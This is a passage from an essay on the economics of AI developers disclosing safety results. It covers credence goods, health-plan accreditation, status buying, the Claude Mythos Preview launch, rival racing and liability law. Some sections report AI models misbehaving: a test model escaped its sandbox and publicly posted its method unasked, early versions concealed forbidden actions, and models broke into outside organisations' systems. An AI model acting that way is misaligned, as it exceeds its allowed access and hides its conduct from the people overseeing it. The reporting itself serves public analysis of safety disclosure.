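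The problem with this argument is that a developer with large profits still needs a reason to spend them on testing. It has to expect some benefit from publishing, or have leaders who want to publish anyway. A developer without profits may also be able to pay for testing. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, yet it publishes system cards, and investors can cover such losses for years if they expect growth.

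A developer's size matters more than its margins to whether it can afford testing. A $20 million testing programme would have taken about 0.1% of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue that quarter, but all the revenue of a company with sales of $20 million. The argument is therefore most convincing for small developers and for firms that sell cheap access to models anyone can download. They may have to rely on tests that others have paid for.

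### When buyers can't judge what they bought

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't fully judge its quality even after using it. Someone who asks a chatbot a legal question, for instance, may never find out that the answer was wrong. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) adds this problem to Hotelling's model. Each of two developers chooses between an ordinary model and a more reliable one, which is slower and costs more to develop and run. A developer of a reliable model can buy truthful certification, which covers both outside audits and system cards with checkable contents. But only some buyers understand the certification, and the rest mostly respond to price and speed.

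Both developers can settle on low quality, as an example with *t* still at 10 shows. Greater reliability is worth $12 to each user, but slower answers reduce that value by $2 and running the model costs the developer an extra $1. Each user who switches therefore creates a net benefit of $9 before development costs. The example ignores what the developer spends on certification. If 25% of buyers understand the certification, reliability adds only $3 to what the average buyer will pay, and the slower answers and extra running costs cancel that out. A developer that builds the reliable model still earns $5, minus whatever it spent on development, so neither developer builds it.

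If 75% of buyers understand the certification, reliability adds $9 to what the average buyer will pay. The first developer to build the reliable model then earns $7.20 before development costs, so it is willing to spend up to $2.20 on development. If only 25% understand it, one reliable developer would still serve half the buyers and create benefits worth $4.50. Society would gain if development cost less than $4.50, but no developer would pay for it. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

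In the model, neither developer pays for certification if both build reliable AI systems, because certification wouldn't win customers from the other. The implication for publication is that two safe developers could both leave their safety unproven.

Standard tests and clearer certificates could raise the share of buyers who understand the certificate from 25% to 75%. If the reliable model costs $2 to develop, one developer would then build it, and the other would keep selling the ordinary model to people who care more about speed and price. This remedy works only through buyers who understand the certificate, so publishing longer documents that few people can interpret would achieve little.

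A minimum standard would ban the ordinary model, whether or not buyers understand the difference. Both developers would have to build the reliable model, for a net benefit of $5. But if development cost each developer $5, the standard would do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think such standards suit medicine, legal compliance and safety-critical software better than casual drafting, where a fast, cheap and less reliable tool may be enough.

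Liability changes the developer's costs. If only 25% of buyers understood certification, an extra $6 per user in expected damages from selling the ordinary model would give the developer as strong an incentive to build the reliable model as if 75% understood it. However, courts must be able to trace the harm to the developer, and excessive liability could keep useful products off the market or make models refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the remedies by reducing liability for developers that meet certification or audit requirements. Of these proposals, this gives developers the most direct reason to let outsiders see their results, since they would benefit even if no customer read them.

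Buyers in this model don't become suspicious when a developer has no certificate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model differs from unraveling in this way. If buyers who couldn't read a certificate still noticed that one was missing, reliable developers would gain more from having one. The model also uses a single share of buyers who understand certificates for the whole market, although a bank can hire experts to interpret test results and a student usually can't. The trap is therefore more plausible for consumer chatbots than for systems sold to large firms.

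### What American health plans did

The American market for health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that mostly limit members to their own network of doctors, offers a field test. From 1991, HMOs could apply for accreditation to the NCQA, an independent non-profit that checked whether they met its standards for managing care. Anyone could look up the outcome for free, including refusals. Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, studied 901 plans in 3,020 counties from 1991 to 1998 to find out which ones applied and whether the number of competitors made a difference.

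By the end of 1998, only 36% of plans had applied, although they had 69% of all members. The fee was $10,000, and preparation cost another $20,000 to $90,000. For a plan of average size, with about 90,000 members, the highest total came to about $1.10 per member. The NCQA also invited plans to release standard statistics, such as breast cancer screening rates, at no charge, but only 27% did so in 1998. Collecting the data took work, but expense and effort alone probably don't explain why so few plans took part.

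Jin found that each additional competitor made a plan about 10% less likely to apply for accreditation, a form of disclosure, after allowing for differences in costs and local demand. Yet counties with many plans had the earliest applications. They were more likely than other counties to have at least one plan apply, but less likely to have every plan apply. This suggests that plans used accreditation to stand out. The first accredited plan in a county would gain much more than the sixth because none of its competitors would be accredited yet.

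Jin also examined how plans responded to each other. Plans with few competitors showed a weak tendency to do what those competitors did, while plans with many tended to do the opposite. Competitors might behave alike simply because they faced the same local conditions, so Jin repeated the analysis using the decisions of the competitors' sister companies in other areas and found a similar pattern.

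These results contradict the simplest version of unraveling, in which the number of competitors makes no difference. They are weaker evidence for Hotz and Xiao's explanation, because Jin related disclosure to the number of competitors but did not test whether it lowered prices. Jin also warns that the link may not be causal, since plans that disclosed may have preferred to enter areas with few competitors. Poor quality was another reason for not disclosing. A study summarised by PNHP, an American doctors' group, found that as many as half of the plans in the NCQA's statistics programme stopped releasing their scores in 1998 and 1999, and that low-scoring plans were over three times more likely to stop than the best ones.

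The comparison with AI is closest for large customers. Some big employers, such as Xerox, required or requested accreditation before contracting with an HMO, and a large firm can make similar demands of an AI developer. But the NCQA gave every applicant one of four grades, so two accredited plans could look much the same. AI developers have no common grade, so buyers may still see important differences when a second developer publishes its results.

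The typical HMO also faced more competitors, about ten in each county by 1998, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems. Jin's finding that plans in less crowded markets leaned towards copying each other may therefore be the better guide to those companies, though it is less certain than the finding for crowded markets. The latter fits firms that sell access to cheap, similar models. Neither finding applies well to tests for dangers to the public, because poor care at an HMO harms its own members, who have a reason to look for a better plan.

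## The view that status-driven buying favours impressive results

A buyer may pay more for an AI system because a safety result impresses other people, even if the buyer has no use for the result. A bank may never need a model that can break into a web browser, for example, but it may want its clients to know that it was among the first to get one. Selling to such buyers gives a developer a reason to publish results that attract attention, which may not be the results that matter most for safety.

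### How a product confers status

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen described conspicuous consumption, or spending that displays wealth. One of his examples is dressing servants in livery and giving them spacious quarters. Visitors draw conclusions about the employer from the servants' uniforms, and the employer is partly paying for that impression.

In *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, Bagwell and Bernheim (1996) asked when people will pay more for a product that works no better. In their model, competition pushes the price of "budget" brands down to the cost of making them. "Luxury" brands work no better, but people who want to advertise their wealth pay more for them, and the makers of these brands earn profits that competition would normally eliminate.

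Even buyers who care a great deal about status won't ordinarily pay extra for a name if extra display is always less of a sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one, a condition economists call single crossing. Rich people can then prove their wealth by buying more or better goods sold at cost. The high price of an AI model is poor evidence that buyers are paying for the name, because a more expensive model is often a better one.

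Status can even make buyers more sensitive to price. *Persuasive Advertising in Conformist and Snobbish Markets* (Dalmia, 2019) distinguishes snobbish markets, where a product loses appeal as more people buy it, from conformist markets, where it gains appeal. A market is snobbish if buyers mainly hope others will think highly of them, and conformist if they mainly fear others will look down on them. In the model, advertising strengthens whichever motive is present, because it makes onlookers more aware of what a brand implies about its buyers.

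The earlier Hotelling example can show a simplified version of this. In that example, two sellers each charge $10, and a seller that cuts its price to $9 wins 55% of buyers. Suppose buyers also like popularity, and each would value a product $4 more if everyone else bought it than if nobody else did. The same price cut now wins 58% of buyers, because each new customer makes the product more attractive to the next. Both sellers end up charging $6. If buyers instead value exclusivity by the same amount, the price cut wins less than 54%, and both sellers end up charging $14.

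AI probably has buyers of both sorts. A firm that adopts ChatGPT to avoid seeming behind the times is following the crowd, while a firm that wants early access to an unreleased model is trying to stand out. The idea that status makes buyers less sensitive to price applies only to the second firm. In a conformist market, a developer whose safety results attract publicity could set off a price war, which Hotz and Xiao also feared, though for a different reason.

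Onlookers also have to know what somebody bought. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, simulated this with characters run by language models. For five simulated days, the characters shopped for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. In one version, they then went on first dates, where they could see what their partner was wearing. In that version, they bought more status goods, such as Rolex watches, and prices rose. Without the dates, prices stayed flat. The same happened with invented products that the language models couldn't have read about.

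When the researchers held prices at their starting level, the characters bought even more status goods, so high prices weren't what made the goods desirable. Cheap goods can therefore carry status, at least in a simulation. The characters were imitating consumers on dates, which is quite different from a company choosing software. But visibility should matter for companies too, because a firm that builds its product on Claude and never mentions it can't impress its customers with that choice.

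### Two kinds of status in AI

An organisation may want people to see that it uses the most powerful system, or that it chose a responsible developer. A developer has to publish different things to satisfy each wish.

Buyers who want to be associated with power will value a record score on a hard test, especially if no rival comes close. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can serve them just as well, so these buyers reward the worse result for safety. A finding that a model can't help anyone make a weapon is good for safety, but onlookers may ignore it or think the model is weak. An ordinary error rate won't impress them either.

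Cross and colleagues describe a 1995 model by Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which people abandon a fashion once lower-status buyers take it up. Similarly, a record score stops setting a buyer apart once other models match it. The developer therefore has a reason to publish a record score at launch, and much less reason to publish evaluations that take longer, such as a study of how often the model misled its users over six months.

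Buyers who want to be associated with responsibility will value outside testing, restraint and candour. They may even welcome a published failure, provided that the developer found it before release and acted on it. Their demand should produce better disclosure than demand from buyers who want to be associated with power. But most onlookers will never read a system card, so they will judge a developer by things they can easily see, such as the length of the card or a refusal to release a model. A developer could satisfy them with a long document that leaves out the most important result.

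A single announcement can appeal to both kinds of buyer. A developer that says its model is too dangerous to release is claiming to have an exceptionally powerful model and the restraint to hold it back.

### What a developer earns by publishing

An illustration with invented numbers shows how status could affect publication. Suppose a buyer values a system at

*v* + *s*·*m* − *p*,

where *v* is what the system is worth for the buyer's own work and *p* is its price. The system's standing among onlookers is *m*, and *s* is what the buyer would pay for one more unit of standing. Let *s* be $40. Publishing a striking capability result adds 0.5 to *m*, and publishing a failure takes away 0.3.

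The system is worth $20 more to the buyer if the developer publishes only the striking result (40 × 0.5), and $8 more if it publishes both (40 × 0.2). The developer can raise its price by up to these amounts, so it does best by leaving out the failure. But if *s* is zero, neither result brings in any money, and the developer publishes nothing if disclosure costs anything. This assumes that buyers learn nothing about *v* from the results. A quality-driven buyer would pay for a result that was informative about *v*.

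Buyers' concern for status can therefore make a developer more likely to publish something, while also increasing what it gains by leaving out failures. If publishing the striking result costs $10 per buyer, the developer publishes it only when *s* is above $20. Leaving out the failure is worth 0.3 × *s*, which is $12 when *s* is $40 and $24 when *s* is $80.

A rule that made developers publish all their results or none would help in this example, because publishing both still earns $8. But the rule would backfire if the failure took away 0.6 instead of 0.3, because publishing both would then lose the developer $4, so it would publish neither.

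Unraveling could correct the bias if onlookers noticed a missing result and lowered the system's standing by more than 0.3. But onlookers are even less likely than buyers to know which tests a developer ran. A status-driven buyer that noticed the gap might not complain, because its own standing would suffer if the failure became public, and it would rather hear about the failure in private.

Now suppose onlookers admire candour, so publishing the failure adds 0.1 to *m*. Publishing both results then earns $24, and the developer has no reason to hide the failure. Many developers will have customers of each kind. In this example, publishing the failure makes the system more valuable to the average buyer only if more than three-quarters of buyers have onlookers who admire candour.

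None of these sums measures a benefit to society. Dalmia treats the total amount of status as fixed, so when one buyer gains status, another loses it. The public benefits only if it learns something useful from what the developer publishes.

### What Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a natural test case, because the company published both impressive and embarrassing results about a model that most customers couldn't buy.

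The impressive results concerned hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model wrote a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the test. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

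The company withheld most of the details because software makers had not yet repaired over 99% of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published hashes, short codes computed from the secret documents, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that anyone could check it against its hash. A hash can show that Anthropic had a document in April, but not that the flaw in it was serious. On severity, the company reported that outside contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them.

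The embarrassing results are mostly in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which runs to about 245 pages. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, meaning the one that behaved most as intended, but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them on harder climbs. Anthropic's separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, covers this risk.

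In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox (a computer sealed off for testing) and contact the researcher in charge. It escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Early versions also took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Anthropic said it had seen no clear case of this in the final version.

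The escape is a failure that also shows the model's skill, so a developer seeking a reputation for power would be happy to publish it. Anthropic's other admissions lack that appeal. It disclosed that it found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It also reported that when it checked early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, the contributions turned out to be smaller than staff had first thought, or different. A developer that cared only about looking powerful would have left these admissions out. Publishing them is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the status view, since few onlookers will have read that far. Publishing them also fits a developer that wants a reputation for candour, or one that wants to inform people.

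The launch also gave buyers something to display. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase. These partners would use the model to secure their own software, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

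### The charge of fear-based marketing

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that Altman made his accusation on the Core Memory podcast. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he called the launch "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening to drop a bomb on people while offering them a bomb shelter for $100 million. The comparison is unfair on one point, because Anthropic's announcement said it was giving away $100 million worth of use. Altman also argued that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases, so he was promoting his own company's policy as well as criticising a rival's.

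Critics without a competing product made similar charges. In an interview, the security researcher Bruce Schneier called the fear around the model mostly "marketing hype" and said many smaller models were just as capable (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*).

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took a different view in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He sympathised with the cynics, because Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and then, two months later, released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. But he could believe that the model was better at finding and exploiting flaws and that the cautious release was justified. He thought that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the dangers they describe, and that the policies that follow from this belief also happen to suit the business.

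Thompson's examples include a new rule that Anthropic would keep all customer data from Fable for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. The company justified this on safety grounds and said it wouldn't train on the data. Thompson suspects that it eventually will, because the data is so valuable. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. If Thompson is correct, the Mythos warning could easily have been both sincere and commercial, so it is a mistake to ask which it was.

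### Whether the warning was warranted

The evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous is strongest for writing attacks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equally good based on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests too easy for both models to show much difference.

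British government testers also found a real improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, with the clearest gains on simulated attacks that take many steps. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

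The evidence is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that these organisations were also spending much more on the search, partly with Anthropic's free credits, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

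Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that general release would probably have forced software makers to repair flaws much faster. This is a good case for some kind of warning. But Anthropic's announcement claimed near the top that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and finding flaws is the skill in which its lead over earlier models is least certain. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote for Anthropic in May that they had been most concerned about the ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic may have featured the count so prominently because it is easier for onlookers to understand than that ability, though the flaws also needed repairing.

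### Why the episode cannot show motive

Even if testers agreed on exactly how dangerous Mythos Preview was, they would not know why Anthropic published what it did. A cautious company would have restricted the model and explained the danger, but so would a company that wanted its model to look powerful and exclusive.

A company short of computing power might also have limited the release. Pouladian (2026), in *The Compute Confession*, argues that hardware was the main reason and that Anthropic couldn't afford to run the model for everyone. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reported the same month that the company was having capacity problems, with more outages and repeated price increases. These reports make a shortage plausible, but they don't show that it determined the release, since Anthropic could have had both too little computing power and real concerns about safety.

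The strongest evidence that Anthropic was really concerned is that it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely from 24 February, which it had never done for an earlier model. The review was private, so it had little marketing value at the time. But the public knows about it only because Anthropic described it in the system card, and real concern explains the review better than it explains the publicity six weeks later. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't settle whether concern was the motive either, because the company said the policy had not required it to hold the model back.

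Anthropic's later conduct can also be read in more than one way. It said in April that it was waiting for safeguards, and its release of Fable in June supports that account, but it may also have acquired more computers by then. In October it expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals fewer restrictions on its most capable models, with three levels of access. On its page about *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it still warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks. Vetting customers by profession makes more sense as a precaution than as a way to save computing power, but it also keeps the product exclusive.

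The Mythos announcement is only one decision by one company. A more revealing case would involve a danger that impresses nobody. If Anthropic discovered that a model gave subtly bad medical advice, for example, publishing this prominently would not make the model seem more powerful. Records of what Anthropic's executives discussed before April would also be useful evidence.

### Whether organisations buy AI for prestige

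Direct evidence that organisations buy AI for prestige is scarce. The best-known suggestion that they might comes from the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. Before Mythos launched, he wrote that if rumours about its price were true, the most powerful models might become Veblen goods, which people want more when the price rises (*Jevon & Veblen walk into a data center*). He compared them to resold Nike shoes and places at elite universities.

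His main example is a start-up founder who might have to pay six times as much for a better model because a competitor that had it could offer features she couldn't match. This doesn't fit the label, because she would welcome a lower price and would want the model's capability even if nobody knew which model she used. The eventual price of Mythos Preview was within the range Tunguz had heard and five times that of Anthropic's previous best model, but a high price alone can't show that buyers were paying for prestige.

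The list of Glasswing partners doesn't show it either. JPMorganChase may have enjoyed appearing beside Apple and Microsoft, but it also has a lot of software to protect, and the first $100 million of use was free to participants. In the illustration's terms, *s* could be close to zero for most companies. To measure *s*, a developer could offer similar companies the same model and let only half of them say publicly that they use it. If the companies allowed to do so were willing to pay more, the difference would be a rough estimate of what the publicity was worth to them.

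## The view that rivals, liability and law matter more than buyers

When a developer publishes evidence that its AI system is dangerous, the readers include competitors, lawyers and regulators as well as customers. Any of the first three can harm the developer more than a few customers impressed by the disclosure can help it. On this view, customers have little influence on disclosure, whether they buy on price, quality or status.

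### What a rival learns from a warning

Haotian Ding, a finance researcher at Renmin University of China, models the influence of competitors in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In the model, a developer finds proof that its system is dangerous, for example that it can break into widely used software. If the developer publishes a warning, outsiders can verify it and defenders can repair the software. The warning contains no performance scores or technical instructions, but dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor that reads it learns that the developer may be ahead.

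The competitor then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, perhaps by starting a training run early. The warning is a reason to keep to its planned pace, because rushing is riskier when the danger is real. It is also a reason to speed up, because catching up is worth more if the developer has reached a milestone and the market is still open.

Suppose 60% of the developers that find a danger are advanced (*q* = 0.6), and the competitor expects to gain from speeding up if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that it faces an advanced developer (*u* = 0.4). If developers published every danger they found, the competitor would speed up after every warning.

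But developers can stay silent, and advanced ones have more to lose. Let a speed-up cost an advanced developer 2 units (*K_H*) and a less advanced one 1 unit (*K_L*). Warning brings a benefit *b*, which includes a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the developer too. It also has a cost, such as outside validation, which varies evenly from 0 to 5 (*C* = 5). If the competitor speeds up after a share *x* of warnings, a developer warns only when its cost is below

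*b* − *K*·*x*.

Because *K* is larger for advanced developers, they stay silent more often, even with identical evidence of danger.

The competitor allows for this. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced developers would stay silent that a warning would no longer be a good enough reason to hurry. If it never sped up, 60% of warnings would come from advanced developers and it would be missing an opportunity. In equilibrium it speeds up just often enough that exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced developers. It speeds up every time only if *b* reaches a threshold:

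*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*)·*u*·(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*) = 2 + 0.16/0.2 = 2.8.

Below the threshold, it speeds up after a share *b*/*b*† of warnings.

| | *b* = 1.5 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings after which the competitor speeds up | 54% | 71% |
| Dangers that advanced developers publish | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Dangers that less advanced developers publish | 19.3% | 25.7% |
| Dangers that either would publish if no competitor reacted | 30% | 40% |

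In both columns, fear of the competitor cuts the number of dangers that developers publish, by 71% for advanced developers and 36% for less advanced ones. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but if the model is right, the public hears least from the developers whose systems are most worrying.

### When stronger demand speeds up the race

Ding counts publicity and subsidies as part of *b*, and any extra business a developer wins by publishing a warning could count too, though the paper doesn't discuss customers who reward warnings. On this reading, stronger demand for disclosure brings more warnings and more racing. If customers raise *b* from 1.5 to 2, developers publish 171 of every 1,000 dangers instead of 129, and the competitor speeds up in 122 cases instead of 69.

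More warnings could therefore make accidents more likely. Suppose that defenders who act on a warning reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and that a speed-up raises it by 5. The average warning then lowers the risk by about 0.3 points when *b* is 1.5, but raises it by about 0.6 points when *b* is 2. Accident risk is lowest when *b* is 0.84, so a modest reward from customers would help but a large one would do harm. Ding shows that if preventing an accident is a developer's only reason to warn, voluntary warnings always lower the risk, because the developer wouldn't otherwise accept the cost of warning. That guarantee no longer holds when customers reward warnings, because the developer then has another reason to issue them.

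Customers' rewards can also lead developers to warn when none otherwise would. When *b* is 1 or less in this example, developers may all stay silent because each expects its competitor to treat any warning as proof of a big lead. Ding argues that a stricter test of what the competitor could reasonably believe rules this outcome out. If it did occur, a reward that raised *b* above 1 would end it.

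The model covers only one competitor and only dangers that suggest technical progress. A competitor learns little about who is ahead from a finding that a chatbot flatters its users, so fear of rivals can't explain why a developer would hide it. If a developer's lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the competitor. And when a developer publishes impressive scores alongside its warning, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the competitor doesn't need to infer progress from the warning.

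Developers react to news of each other's progress. Ding notes that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumours were about mathematics, and a safety warning might not have the same effect.

Competitors can also prompt each other to disclose more. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox and broken into systems at Hugging Face. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, a consultant's article (Brinsa, 2026), reports that this led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in some cases months earlier, and disclosed this nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Once one developer has admitted to a type of failure, a second loses less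 by admitting to it, and outsiders are more likely to ask the second developer about it.

### Published risks as evidence in court

A bad result about flattery may not help a competitor, but it can help someone who sues the developer. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records and the system card describes the same failure, the customer's lawyers can argue that the developer knew about the problem, and the developer can answer that it gave a warning. Publication can therefore help or hurt the developer in court, and it probably hurts more than it helps when the injured person never saw the warning.

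Legal risk works like any other disclosure cost. In the earlier example, where publishing costs $10 and buyers pay $1 for each point of safety, developers that score above 20 publish. If publishing also added $15 in expected legal costs, only those above 50 would publish. Bad results are more useful to plaintiffs than good ones, so developers with poor scores have even more reason to stay silent.

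Forcing developers to publish test results may reduce testing, an effect Polinsky and Shavell (2012) study in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe, which makes it worth $80 to a buyer, or risky, which makes it worth $20. An untested system sells for $50. A developer that can hide a bad result gets $80 or $50, which averages $65, so it would pay up to $15 for the test. If the law makes it publish every result, it gets $80 or $20, which averages $50, the same as without testing, so any cost of testing deters it.

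For any given set of results, buyers are better off if developers must publish them. But Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because firms learn more when they can withhold bad results. This also holds when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, mandatory and voluntary disclosure do equally well, since buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. However, a catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer can pay, in which case buyers couldn't count on full compensation.

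Tim Friehe and Elisabeth Schulte returned to this problem in a 2026 paper in *Economics Letters*, which Ding cites for its analysis of how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect testing. They consider the roles of observability, liability and correlation between the risks of different products. Correlation is likely in AI, because developers build their systems in similar ways. A trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may well defeat another's, so a developer that publishes it may also expose a weakness in its rivals' products. Friehe and Schulte's earlier paper, *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, examines products that need a regulator's approval. It finds that a firm may test too little if it isn't liable for all the harm it causes, and that firms may test too much whether or not they are fully liable.

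A developer may also avoid a test because it doubts it could keep the result secret. Lee shows in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* that strict liability can lead a seller to test too little for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. Strict liability can also lead the seller to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. Protecting whistle-blowers therefore makes hiding a result riskier, but it may also lead some developers not to test.

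Keeping test results secret will soon protect developers less in Europe. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes effect on 9 December 2026 (Campbell and Fields, 2026, *5 Risks For US Cos. From New EU Product Liability Directive*). A court will be able to order a company to hand over commercially sensitive evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, expect companies to have little choice but to comply. If a plaintiff can get a test result anyway, publishing it adds less to the developer's legal risk, though it still alerts potential plaintiffs that there is something to sue over.

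Disclosure laws can also make companies less afraid to volunteer information. Since 2005 the United States has required listed companies to describe the main risks to their business. An HKUST (2022) summary of research at its business school reports that companies that had avoided describing their risks issued more forward-looking statements after the rule took effect. Managers believed that lawsuits over such statements had become less likely. But the researchers also note complaints about boilerplate, and an AI developer that fears lawsuits may prefer general warnings to a precise failure rate.

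### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has already turned its attention to a developer's safety claims. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). A day earlier, technology leaders had signed an accord at the White House promising to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

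On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, that the agency wanted marketing materials and records of security incidents and safeguards. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Neither step shows that a developer broke the law. Brinsa points out that, as of early October, the FTC had not said which products it was examining or whether it suspected deception, unfairness or both.

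Under the rules on deception, a company risks much more by giving false reassurance than by being candid. It breaks the rules if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, and it needs evidence for an objective claim before making it. Brinsa gives the example of a seller telling a business in a sales presentation that the AI agents run in contained environments. Silence also carries some risk, because the FTC's policy on unfairness mentions sellers that withhold or fail to produce critical information. A developer worried about the FTC therefore has good reason to drop claims it can't support, and less reason to hide its failures.

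The inquiry may do more to discourage third-party assurance. The FTC plans to request information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that expects a regulator to ask for its evaluator's files may give the evaluator less access. But the inquiry is poor evidence that regulators punish developers for admitting failures, because FTC officials say it began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

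### What the law requires developers to publish

California has gone furthest in the United States towards replacing voluntary disclosure with a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of rules and cases on AI compliance, quotes the legislature's finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient". Legislators thought that customers and other influences on developers had not produced enough disclosure.

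The law focuses on catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crime by an AI system acting on its own, or loss of control over the system.

All developers of the most advanced models must publish a short report by the time they release a model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and limits. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. They can remove trade secrets and details that would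 endanger security, but JD Supra's *California SB 53* notes that they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

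New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says the act also requires confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since August 2025, as the closest existing parallel to the California law. The EU rules require developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, but most of the resulting documents go to regulators. The public is entitled to a summary of the training data.

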